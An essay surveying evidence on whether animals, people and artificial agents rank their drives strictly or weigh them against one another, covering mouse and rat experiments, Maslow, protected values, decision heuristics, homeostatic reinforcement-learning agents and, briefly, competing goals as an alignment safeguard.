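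A later experiment is harder to reconcile with a strict ranking. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) put a sexually receptive female into the home cages of 16 male mice for 20 minutes at a time. They tested each male after free access to food, after 18 and 48 hours without it, and in two conditions of artificial hunger. With food in the cage, hungrier males spent less time on mating. But the female's presence reduced how much the males ate at every level of hunger, even after 48 hours without food. After the experimenters removed her, the males ate more than they did at the same stage of sessions without a female.

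Mice that had fasted for two days ate less when a female arrived, and hunger reduced their mating. If either drive had strict priority over the whole 20 minutes, the other shouldn't have reduced it. A defender of strict ranking could say that the order changed from minute to minute, but would then need to explain what changed it, and the obvious candidate is the strength of the drives.

Other pairs of drives looked more one-sided. When the visitor was a subordinate male, hungry residents fought less, especially with food in the cage, but his presence didn't make them eat less. This could mean that hunger outranks aggression, or that a weak rival wasn't much of a threat. Repeating the test with a stronger rival would help distinguish the two.

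The experiment also casts doubt on treating hunger as a single quantity. Female visitors were less willing to mate after 48 hours without food, but making them hungry by switching on their AgRP neurons had no such effect. A long fast makes an animal want food and also lowers its blood sugar, body fat and several hormones, whereas switching on these neurons in a well-fed mouse leaves its reserves intact. Models that give each drive one number, whether they add or rank the numbers, leave out this difference.

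### Two kinds of pain and a smell of fox

Hunger can also weaken a rival drive before the two compete. Alhadeff, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain by a Competing Need State*, studied mice that had gone 24 hours without food. According to Neuroscience News' *Being Hungry Turns Off Perception of Chronic Pain*, these mice reacted normally to sudden pain. They reacted much less than well-fed mice to the lasting pain of inflammation, as if they had taken an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Unlike well-fed mice, hungry mice didn't avoid a place where they had experienced inflammatory pain. About 300 AgRP neurons that connect to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay for pain signals, were enough to produce the effect.

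Hunger seems to have reduced the lasting pain the mice felt, rather than leaving them to feel it in full and decide that food mattered more. J. Nicholas Betley, who led the research, describes a competition that takes place before the animal perceives the pain. In the terms used earlier, hunger changes the score for pain and not just the weight on it, so the drives interact, and the result isn't evidence that mice rank hunger above lasting pain. Their response to sudden pain doesn't show that they rank it above hunger either, because pulling a paw away from something hot takes a moment and doesn't make the mouse miss any food. Even a very hungry animal has no reason not to do it.

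Pain signals can also suppress feeding. Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, activated neurons that carry pain signals to a feeding centre in mice. The mice ate less often and worked less for food. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, report that AgRP neurons strengthen the brain's dopamine response to food and weaken its response to other rewards. Hunger therefore seems to make food more attractive and other rewards less attractive at the same time, which a sum with fixed weights on separate drives cannot describe.

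Experiments that set hunger against fear provide the best hint of a sharp boundary. The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* describes unpublished results in which mice that could smell a predator put food first only when Betley's team had activated enough of their hunger neurons. The number needed differed from one mouse to another. *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* reports that mice were much less anxious after 24 hours without food than after 12 hours or when well fed. *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks* (2023) reports that introducing a predator suppressed the hunger neurons, while a greater need for calories made mice look for food more under threat. A mouse that switches abruptly from hiding to eating could have a strict priority that begins at a certain level of hunger, or two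 drives whose strengths cross at that level.

### What a rat knows about thirst

An animal can also ignore what it needs because it hasn't learned that the thing would help. In the late 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson taught hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats showed no preference for the action that used to produce sugar water, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Bernard Balleine similarly found that rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry pressed just as much when full, unless they had previously eaten that food while full.

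Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, tested this with different degrees of thirst. Thirty-two thirsty rats learned to press a lever for a flavoured solution. They had already tasted the solution, either while thirsty or while they had free access to water. Lopez and colleagues then counted how often the rats pressed the lever when it no longer delivered anything.

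| State when first tasting the solution | State when tested | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the rats in the top row pressed reliably less than the others. The rats in the second row weren't thirsty either, but they had never tried the solution when they weren't thirsty, and they worked for it as though they were thirsty. Similarly, in an experiment that *Preference vs Aversion* describes, rats that fell ill after drinking sugar water kept pressing a lever for it until they tasted it again and found they no longer liked it. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* replicated Balleine's result and found that the size of the effect depends on how much training the rats have had.

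This matters for any test of whether one need outranks another. If a thirsty rat goes to the food lever because it hasn't learned how good the drink is when it is thirsty, an observer might wrongly conclude that food comes first. A fair test needs animals that have tried both rewards in every condition the experimenter plans to use. The finding also complicates Byrnes's idea that choices depend on how strong the drives are at the time, since the rats' behavior at the lever depended instead on their past experience of the reward.

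Byrnes compares these findings with an apparent exception in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge raised rats that had never been short of salt, and sprayed disgustingly salty water into their mouths whenever a small stick came out of the wall. The rats learned to avoid the stick. The experimenters then injected them with chemicals that produce a strong need for salt, and almost at once the rats went to the stick and gnawed it, although they had never had the chance to learn that salt is good when the body lacks it.

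Byrnes thinks timing may explain the difference. The salty water came within seconds of the stick's appearance, while a rat that pressed the lever still had to walk to a food tray and open a flap. This fits Balleine's rats well. Those that had trained while hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain learns a general sense of how good a plan is, which can spread back over many steps, while the gut reactions that depend directly on bodily need respond only to what is about to happen. If he is right, the same rat at the same moment can value food highly at the lever and hardly at all at the flap, and neither one set of weights nor one strict ranking would describe both valuations.

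### Maslow's hierarchy

The psychologist Abraham Maslow published the best-known ranking of human needs in 1943. He put physiological needs first, followed by safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation, which means becoming everything one is capable of becoming. Gajderowicz, Fox and Grüninger, in *General Model of Human Motivation and Goal Ranking*, give the usual reading, which is that people must satisfy the earlier needs before moving on to the later ones.

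Maslow himself warned readers not to assume that one need must be completely satisfied before the next appears. He guessed that an average citizen might be 85 per cent satisfied in physiological needs, 70 per cent in safety, 50 per cent in love, 40 per cent in self-esteem and 10 per cent in self-actualisation. Under strict priority, such a person would pursue only the missing 15 per cent of her physiological needs. Maslow also listed exceptions, including people who care more about esteem than love and martyrs who give up everything for an ideal. His theory is therefore closer to a set of weights that fall as needs are met than to a strict ranking.

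The evidence for even this looser version is weak. A 1976 review by Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell found only partial support for a hierarchy of needs. Surveys taken at a single point in time gave no clear evidence that the need a person is most deprived of dominates the others, except perhaps for self-actualisation. Studies that followed people over time didn't support the claim that satisfying one level activates the next. Much of this research relied on employee questionnaires, and few of the employees were likely to be starving or in danger, so it is a weak test of the lowest needs, where strict priority is most plausible.

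In 2011, Louis Tay and Ed Diener analysed surveys of 60,865 people in 123 countries, many of them poor. People tended to meet their needs in roughly Maslow's order, with food and shelter early. But this order made little difference to how much each need contributed to well-being. Friendship and respect were associated with feeling good even among people who lacked basic necessities.

This rules out the idea that higher needs mean nothing to someone who is hungry, but it doesn't show what that person would choose. A hungry person may be happier for having friends and still choose a meal over an evening with them. The tendency to meet basic needs first could also come from cost or government policy. People may get food before respect because food is easier to obtain.

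Gajderowicz and colleagues cite evidence that some groups don't follow Maslow's order strictly. Their computer model of homeless people in a Calgary housing programme gives more weight to needs lower in Maslow's order, but also lets the ranking of goals change as a plan goes well or badly. Food and shelter therefore usually come first in the model, but they don't have strict priority.

### Values that people say they would never trade

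Many people say that no amount of money would persuade them to sell a child or wipe out a species. In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca gave the name "protected values" to commitments that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. Protected values look like the clearest human cases of strict priority.

But Baron and Spranca found that people who refused to make such trades also tended to be insensitive to quantity, which strict priority doesn't predict. Some of them judged an act that destroyed one species to be as bad as an act that destroyed a hundred. Someone who put the survival of species strictly first would consider a hundred extinctions far worse than one, and would accept one to prevent the rest. Protected values also tend to concern a person's own actions, so she may refuse to cause a loss even when someone else will otherwise cause a larger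 one. This makes a protected value closer to a rule against certain acts than to a top-ranked goal.

In 2000 Baron and Sarah Leshner asked how seriously people mean these refusals. Fewer people still called a value absolute after being prompted to think of cases in which the benefit might be great enough to justify the harm. People were also more willing to accept a harm to a protected value when it was small and unlikely. Baron and Leshner suggested that many such refusals are unreflective. Someone who says "never" may be thinking only of typical cases, in which the harm is large and certain and the benefit is money.

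This is evidence against strict priority with no threshold for small risks. A person who ignores very small risks, as Lee-Stronach and Smith each allow, could give the same answers and still refuse any trade whose risk exceeds her threshold. All of this evidence also comes from hypothetical questions. People may say "never" because it sounds principled, then give way because an experimenter presses them. Their choices when a real donation or harm depends on the answer would be more informative.

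### One attribute at a time

People may also follow a priority rule for some choices even if their drives have no fixed ranking. In 1969 Amos Tversky tested this with gambles that differed slightly in the chance of winning and the size of the prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
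| D | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing A with E. They would then prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E to A. A priority rule that treats small differences as ties can produce this circle. Tversky screened 18 students, selected eight who seemed inclined to choose this way, and had them choose between each pair 20 times. Six of the eight reliably showed the circular pattern.

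The result shows that some people can behave this way, but not how many do, because of the screening. When Michael Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez ran similar tests in 2007, they found few people who kept to the pattern. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that much of the evidence for circular preferences actually reflects changing preferences. If someone's ranking of the gambles changes between trials, her most frequent choices can form a circle even if no single ranking is circular. In their own experiment, nearly everyone's choices were consistent with a ranking that varied but was never circular.

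In 2006 Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a more general rule, the priority heuristic. For gambles with possible gains, a person compares reasons in a fixed order:

1. She looks at the worst outcome of each gamble. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, she takes the gamble with the better worst outcome.
2. If not, she looks at how likely the worst outcomes are. If the chances differ by at least ten percentage points, she takes the gamble whose worst outcome is less likely.
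3. If not, she takes the gamble with the larger top prize.

The rule accounts for Allais's example. It selects the certain $2,400 at the first step, because the draw may pay nothing. In the second choice, both gambles may pay nothing and the chances of that differ by only one percentage point, so the rule selects the larger prize at the third step. Brandstätter and colleagues reported that the heuristic predicted 87 per cent of majority choices across 260 published problems without weighing one reason against another.

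Critics replied that a rule can predict majority choices without describing how anyone makes them. Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen recorded what information people looked at and found that they often moved between a prize and its probability, which suggests that they were combining the two. The heuristic also makes some very implausible predictions. Given a choice between a 90 per cent chance of $100 and a 79 per cent chance of $1,000, it selects the $100 because the chance of getting nothing is 11 points lower. Its proponents accept that it works poorly when one gamble is worth much more on average than the other. But to recognise those cases, a person must already have a rough sense of what each gamble is worth overall.

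Birnbaum and Jeffrey LaCroix devised a more direct test in 2008. They checked whether a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly better prize can together change a person's choice when neither does alone. A rule that considers one reason at a time can't produce this result, because it never adds small differences together. They found that people do combine small differences in this way. The same test would work for drives. An experimenter could add a little food, a little company, or both to one option, and see whether the two together change the choice when neither does alone.

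### Extreme cases and steep drives

The remaining cases are extreme, such as the prisoner who won't give her friends' names under torture. Although she seems to put loyalty above relief from any amount of pain, ordinary weights can produce the same refusal if pain has a ceiling, just as they kept the woman from giving up a whole glass of water for food. Only small betrayals would distinguish ordinary weights from strict priority, because a prisoner with ordinary weights might reveal something trivial to stop severe pain, while one who put loyalty strictly first would refuse.

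It is also unclear how much we can infer from such people. Historians are more likely to record the prisoner who stayed silent than the many who talked, and she may have stayed silent because she adopted a rule in advance to avoid weighing anything during an interrogation. Maslow thought that martyrs could bear deprivation partly because their basic needs had been well satisfied early in life. If he was right, those needs are weaker in martyrs than in other people, and martyrs need not rank their drives differently.

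People often trade away air, though the need for it looks even more absolute. A swimmer who dives for a shell gives up a few seconds of breathing for something of little value. If air came strictly first, she wouldn't put her head under water. After two minutes without air, nothing on the sea bed would matter to her. The most likely explanation is that the drive to breathe rises very steeply, so that it is weak enough to trade at first and overwhelming a short time later.

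A steeply rising drive is easy to mistake for one with strict priority. Suppose hunger grows as the fourth power of an animal's food deficit, so its strength is 1 at a deficit of 1 and 10,000 at a deficit of 10. If the attraction of company has a strength of 100, the animal chooses company until the deficit reaches about 3.2, and food after that. An experimenter who tested only deficits of 1 and 10 would see a complete reversal. Doubling the attraction of company moves the switching point only from 3.2 to 3.8, and doubling the switching point requires sixteen times the attraction. If food took strict priority above a fixed level of hunger, the switching point wouldn't move at all, but an experiment that tested widely spaced deficits could easily miss the difference.

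| What the experimenter changes | Strict priority for food above a fixed level of hunger | Hunger that rises steeply |
|---|---|---|
| The attraction of the rival | The switching point stays where it is | The switching point rises a little |
| The size of the meal | Above that level, even a crumb wins | A crumb loses where a full meal wins |
| The chance of getting the meal | Above that level, even a slight chance wins | A slight chance loses where a certain meal wins |

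The last two rows give the easier tests because strict priority makes extreme predictions about them. Betley's mice would be good candidates. If more hunger neurons are needed to overcome the smell of a predator when the smell is stronger or the meal is smaller, then hunger and fear trade off, even if the mouse leaves its hiding place suddenly. If the number stays the same whether the meal is small or large, that would be evidence of a strict priority.

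No one can run such an experiment on torture, but accounts of interrogations could provide some evidence. A prisoner might refuse to name her friends but, in exchange for a night's sleep, give up an old address that she is almost sure they have left. She would then be accepting a small risk to them for her own relief, which she would not do if she put their safety strictly first.

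## Taking turns between drives

While an agent acts, the drives it isn't serving keep growing. The person who minimised her squared deficits alternated between eating and drinking as though food and water were side by side. If they are far apart, an agent that always serves its stronger drive can spend most of its time walking between them.

### Ten minutes between food and water

Suppose an animal's food and water are ten minutes' walk apart. Its food and water deficits each grow by 0.1 units a minute, and a minute of eating or drinking lowers the matching deficit by a net 1 unit. The animal always seeks whichever it lacks more, and stays where it is if the deficits are equal. It starts at the food, with both deficits at 5 units.

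After eating for one minute, the animal is 4 units short of food and 5.1 short of water, so it sets off for the water. When it arrives, it is 5 units short of food and 6.1 short of water. It drinks for two minutes, which leaves it 5.2 units short of food and 4.1 short of water, then walks back. Every later visit follows the same pattern. The animal walks for ten minutes in every twelve, and its combined deficit grows by 1 unit an hour, so it eventually dies even though both supplies are unlimited.

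Now suppose it sets out only when a deficit reaches 10, and clears each deficit completely before it moves on.

| Rule | Walking | Eating and drinking | Spare time | Deficits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve the larger deficit | 10 minutes in 12 | 2 minutes in 12 | None | Grow without limit |
| Set out at 10, stay until 0 | 20 minutes in 121 | 22 minutes in 121 | 79 minutes in 121 | Never above 11 |

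The first animal fails because it compares its deficits at one moment and ignores the walk. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes the standard remedy in reinforcement learning, which is to have the agent maximise the sum of its future rewards, not just the latest one. A patient agent of this kind would stay longer at each place, because every crossing means ten more minutes of growing hunger and thirst. A single function can therefore produce sensible turns without a special rule for taking them, provided the agent looks far enough ahead.

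For an agent that can't plan ahead, adding the drives together may be worse than serving one at a time. If food is at one end of a 10-kilometre road and water is at the other, and the discomfort of each need equals the square of the distance in kilometres to whatever would relieve it, the total discomfort is 100 at either end and 50 in the middle. An agent that always takes the step that lowers the total most will walk to the midpoint and stop there, like Aristotle's man who is equally hungry and thirsty and stays put between food and drink. An agent that picks the more urgent need and ignores the other will at least reach food or water.

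Shortsighted agents are also easy to distract. If the pull of an object is the strength of the drive divided by the distance in metres, a meal with a strength of 50 that is ten metres away has a pull of 5. A phone with a strength of 1 has a pull of 10 if it is in the woman's pocket, 0.1 metres away. Byrnes's wish to put his legs up was also weak, but it could win whenever the footstool was close enough.

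### Staying with the current motive

Bach's MicroPsi limits switching with a selection threshold, a bonus for the motive the agent is already pursuing. Another urge takes over only if it is stronger by more than the bonus. With a threshold of 5 units, the animal that wore itself out walking would stay for ten minutes at each place. Every twenty minutes of walking and feeding would lower its combined deficits by 7 units until it had caught up.

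The right threshold depends on how long the walk takes. With a threshold below 1.1 units, this animal still falls behind on its needs, and if the walk took half an hour, it would need a threshold of at least 3.3.

*Flexible latching* (Rohlfshagen and Bryson, 2010) tested a related device on simulated animals. A latch switches a drive on when the animal's supply falls below one level, and switches it off only when the supply reaches a higher one. Eating and drinking had equal top priority, grooming one another came next, and exploring filled the remaining time. Supplies of food and water fell by 0.1 units a step, and a step of eating or drinking added 1.1.

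Rohlfshagen and Bryson compared three versions. Without a latch, an animal stopped eating as soon as its supply was back at 200 units. With a strict latch, it kept eating until its supply reached a higher level, such as 300, and if something interrupted the meal, it looked for another until it got there. With a flexible latch, it dropped the drive after an interruption if its supply was already above 200. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 5,000, that the animals spent exploring when the upper level was 300.

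| Interruptions each time an animal pursued a drive | Strict latch | Flexible latch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,037 | 2,037 |
| 1 | 1,119 | 1,723 |
| 3 | 57 | 1,458 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,222 |

Grooming held up better under the strict latch, but at five interruptions it fell to a single step, compared with 474 steps under the flexible latch. In a more natural world, where food was scattered and ran out, flexible latching nearly doubled exploration, from 689 steps to 1,289, and made no significant difference to grooming.

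Animals without a latch never groomed or explored in either world. Those lower drives went unmet, like the thirst of the animal that put food first and never drank. Animals whose upper level was only 10 units above the lower one did neither in the first world, even when nothing interrupted them, but had time for a little of both in the more natural one. All the versions had the same fixed priorities, so the experiment measures how much a strict priority depends on the rule for stopping. It doesn't compare strict priority with other ways of combining drives.

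A further test gave the animals much smaller reserves, with a lower level of 40 and an upper level of 45. Rohlfshagen and Bryson's figures for deaths seem to be the average number of steps that an animal spent dead, since they are too large to be numbers of animals. With two interruptions, the figure was 4,551 for the strict latch and 861 for the flexible one. Letting a critical shortage of food stop an animal from drinking, or a critical shortage of water stop it from eating, lowered the flexible latch's figure to 417. With only one interruption, though, this extra rule raised the figure from 0 to 60.

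Latches matter to the argument about utility functions because they give an agent a memory. An animal with 250 units of food may be eating or exploring, depending on whether its supply was more recently below 200 or at 300, so no function of its present supplies alone can predict which. The function also has to include what the animal is doing now. This is a modest addition, since anyone can observe the animal's current activity, and it doesn't reintroduce the sharpshooter function.

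In *Extended Ramp Goal Module*, Gaudl and Bryson (2014) give each need an activation that rises steadily, rises faster while the animal is acting on that need, and resets to its minimum once the animal has satisfied it. The animal acts on the need with the highest activation. Gaudl and Bryson based this on reports that activity in some of the brain's goal-related cells ramps up in a similar way. When nothing interrupted the animals, all of them survived under this rule and under both kinds of latch. With interruptions, fewer died under the ramp than under the flexible latch, although they allow that the latch might do as well with different settings.

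### Mice between two spouts

These are designs for artificial agents, and real animals may take turns differently. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, tested Aristotle's problem on mice that were both hungry and thirsty. Each mouse had its head held still, with one spout for water and one for liquid food at equal distances from its mouth. After one odour, the mouse could lick either spout, and its first lick decided which reward it got. A second odour meant that neither was available. Each reward was only about five millionths of a litre, so a mouse made hundreds of choices before it had had enough. The researchers salted the food so that it would do little to relieve thirst.

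They considered three strategies:

- A mouse with a hierarchy of needs would take one reward until it was full and then turn to the other.
- A mouse that compared its needs would serve the greater one until they were equal, and then alternate regularly.
- A mouse that chose at random would show no pattern.

None of these matched what the 15 mice did. They took one reward many times in a row, then switched suddenly to a long run of the other. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than nine times in ten. The fitted chance of ending a run was about 6 per cent at each choice, so the average run would last about 16 choices.

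The switches seemed to be random. The lengths of the runs fitted a process in which the next choice depends mainly on the last one, and not on how long the run has already gone on. Need still mattered, since a thirstier mouse chose water more often over the session as a whole, but a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. (Richman and colleagues measured each need by how much the mouse went on to eat or drink before it stopped. This takes the measure of need from the behaviour that need is supposed to explain, although an hour's worth of later choices doesn't determine the next one.)

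This is direct evidence against a strict priority between hunger and thirst, at least at the levels these mice reached. It is also evidence against the rule of always acting on the larger squared deficit, which predicts regular alternation.

Artificial thirst had equally unpredictable effects. In two mice that were hungry but not thirsty, Richman and colleagues used light to activate thirst-producing neurons for ten seconds at a time. Sometimes the mouse switched from food to water, and sometimes it kept eating. When it switched, it kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

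Richman and colleagues also recorded from many hundreds of neurons at once, across much of the brain. In the second before the odour arrived, when the mouse couldn't know whether anything would be on offer, about a fifth of these neurons carried information about its next choice. Just before a switch, their activity predicted the mouse's choice less accurately.

They explain these results with a model in which the brain's state moves on a landscape with two hollows, one for seeking food and one for seeking water. Hunger deepens the first hollow and thirst the second. The state usually stays in one hollow, but random fluctuations in neural activity occasionally push it over the ridge into the other. Eating makes the food hollow shallower, so a switch to seeking water becomes more likely, but its timing is still random. In this model, Aristotle's man doesn't stay stuck, because he is nearly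 always in one of the hollows before he sees the food and water, and if he is on the ridge, a fluctuation will push him off it.

Richman and colleagues tested a prediction of the model about thirst without offering any choices. They took the spouts away and switched on the thirst neurons. On average, activity across the brain moved towards the pattern that came before choices of water, then drifted slowly back. As in the model, it moved on some occasions and not on others.

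### A cost for changing over

An economist might explain the runs with a penalty for switching instead of a landscape. Suppose the mouse gives each reward a utility equal to its current need for it, then subtracts the penalty from the reward that would require a switch. Each reward lowers the corresponding need by 1. With a penalty of 7.5, the mouse keeps choosing food until its thirst is 8 points greater than its hunger, then keeps choosing water until its hunger is 8 points greater than its thirst. After the first run, every run is 16 choices long, which matches the average for Richman's mice.

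But a penalty for switching would make every run the same length, and the mice's runs varied. With a 6.1 per cent chance of stopping at each choice, 22 per cent of runs would end within four choices and 13 per cent would go on past 32. It is also unclear what the penalty would represent. The spouts were equally close, so switching meant little more than licking to the other side, and a penalty of seven and a half rewards is large for so little effort. Mice that moved freely between levers and feeding ports also made long runs, even though after every reward they passed through the middle of the chamber, where both levers were equally far away. The penalty might reflect the mental effort of redirecting attention, or a habit of persistence that suits places where food and water are far apart and that mice keep up when they aren't.

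A switching cost explains the mouse's behaviour better if the utilities fluctuate, as Hull supposed that tendencies do. If they fluctuate afresh at each choice, the mouse switches whenever a fluctuation is large enough to outweigh the cost, and its runs vary in length much as they did in the experiment. Timing distinguishes this account from the landscape account, in which a longer wait between choices makes a switch more likely because the brain's state has more time to wander over the ridge. With fresh fluctuations at each choice, the wait makes no difference. Richman and colleagues found that switches did become more likely after longer waits, though their prediction accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation.

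To match this, the fluctuations would have to change gradually from one choice to the next. A utility function with drifting scores and a penalty for switching might then fit the choices about as well as the landscape does. The recordings are better evidence for a standing goal, because they predicted the choice before the mouse had anything to compare.

The landscape is a single function shaped by both needs. But it assigns a height to each brain state rather than a value to each meal, and the mouse doesn't always move to the lowest point. If the randomness is real, Dewey's proof doesn't cover these mice, because it assumes that an agent's history determines what it does next.

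### One learner for each need

The landscape describes how an animal acts on needs it already understands. An animal also has to learn where food and water are, and it may matter whether all the drives share one learning system or each has its own.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared these designs on a small grid with four resources, each concentrated in its own corner. An agent could see only the squares around it and its own four internal levels. Each level started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 a step, and the agent had to learn to keep all four at 5 within a single lifetime of 30,000 steps.

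One design was a single neural network that learned from Keramati and Gutkin's combined reward. The other had four smaller networks with about as many parameters in total, each learning from changes in just one internal level. At every step, each of the four estimated how good each possible move would be for its own need, and the agent took the move with the highest sum of estimates.

The single learner needed a long initial period of random moves, and it did better as Dulberg and colleagues lengthened this period towards 10,000 steps. The four learners needed almost no random moves to do at least as well as the best single learners. Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value that no agent had met before. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the agent with four learners kept them steady.

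Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the separate learners explore for one another. When hunger takes the agent to the food corner, the thirst network also learns what is there, even though the agent was not told to explore. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extends the comparison to a variety of environments. It reports that separate learners also cope better when the environment changes and as the number of needs grows, and attributes this to the same built-in exploration and to more efficient representations.

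The single learner and the separate learners in the 2022 experiment had slightly different goals, though. Dulberg and colleagues used an exponent of 4 and a square root in both designs. In the single learner, this makes a strong need reduce the value of relieving another. In a learner with only one need, the root and the exponent reduce to a square, so the four separate rewards add up to the fall in the sum of squared deficits. The drink that was worth only about 3.4 to a hungry animal under the combined formula would be worth 15 to a separate learner for thirst. This mismatch could explain some of the difference in performance. A single learner rewarded for reducing the sum of squared deficits would make a cleaner comparison.

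The two designs can learn different things even from identical rewards. Suppose a path forks. The left path leads to a junction with food worth 10 in one direction and water worth 10 in the other, and the agent has time for only one. The right path leads, after an equally long walk, to a soup worth 6 to each need. If hunger and thirst have separate learners, each estimates the left path at 10, because it assumes that it will choose the direction at the junction. The estimates add up to 20 for the left path and 12 for the soup, so the agent goes left and gets 10. A single learner rewarded with the sum of the two rewards learns that the left path is worth 10 in total, and takes the soup.

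Each separate learner learns what it could get if it alone controlled the body. The grid in the 2022 experiment couldn't expose this weakness, because no square on it was much use for two needs at once. The result is therefore good evidence that separate learners gather experience more efficiently, but weaker evidence that they make better compromises. It also has no bearing on what a single function can represent. A single network with enough experience might have found the same routes, but in these experiments it learned more slowly and coped worse with unexpected events.

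### Conflict as a safeguard against extremes

Some writers argue that having several drives also keeps an agent from going too far with any one of them. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, recommends giving artificial agents many independent goals that compete for control, as people's do. People eventually leave even a pleasant evening with friends to do something else. Muraven argues that if a designer specifies one goal badly, the others will limit the damage. He accepts that such an agent would be less efficient and more easily distracted, and he does not test the proposal experimentally.

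Part of his case is that fatigue makes holding back competing goals harder the longer a person does it, so a switch becomes increasingly likely. Gaudl and Bryson's waiting needs work in much the same way. Richman's mice apparently showed no such effect. Apart from the influence of their changing needs, a run was no more likely to end after 30 choices than after three. Licking a spout for a few minutes may not be tiring enough to show the effect.

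Conflict between goals doesn't by itself prevent extreme choices. Suppose the woman has ten free hours to divide between work and friends, and each hour is worth 3 points if spent on work and 2 if spent with friends. The goals compete for every hour, yet she does best by working all ten. If each goal's value instead grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, with the same weights of 3 and 2, she does best with about 6.9 hours of work and 3.1 with friends. A single function with diminishing returns produces this balance without any rivalry between separate parts of her mind.

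Diminishing returns lead her to spread her effort but give her no reason to stop. With a thousand hours she would use them all, because the square root keeps rising. If she had a set point, she would have a reason to stop when she reached it. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* centres its case on set points, arguing that organisms keep things such as temperature, hunger and company within a good-enough range, and that too much is as dangerous as too little. On this view an agent is moderate because each of its goals has an optimal zone, and it would still be moderate if it had only one goal.

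Muraven's claim about badly specified goals also depends on how the goals combine. Suppose an agent adds up ten drives. Nine can contribute at most 100 points each, but the tenth, which the designer forgot to cap, contributes one point for every unit of something. Once more than 900 units are available, the tenth drive outweighs all the others together. In an agent with latches, the faulty drive might take all the spare time, as exploring did for Rohlfshagen and Bryson's animals, but a falling supply of food or water would still interrupt it. This protects the agent's own needs, but not anyone else whom the faulty drive might harm.

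Set points don't always prevent extremes either, because an agent that wants only enough may still want to be surer of having it. Suppose the woman has a 1 per cent chance of running out of water, which would lose her 1,000 points. Each water tank she builds cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was, so the first tank saves her 9 points on average, the second 0.9 and the third 0.09. If building a tank means giving up an evening's rest worth 2 points, she builds one and then rests. Her drive to rest keeps her from an extreme here, within an ordinary weighted sum. If she put water strictly first, she would keep building tanks as long as each one made her supply a little safer.
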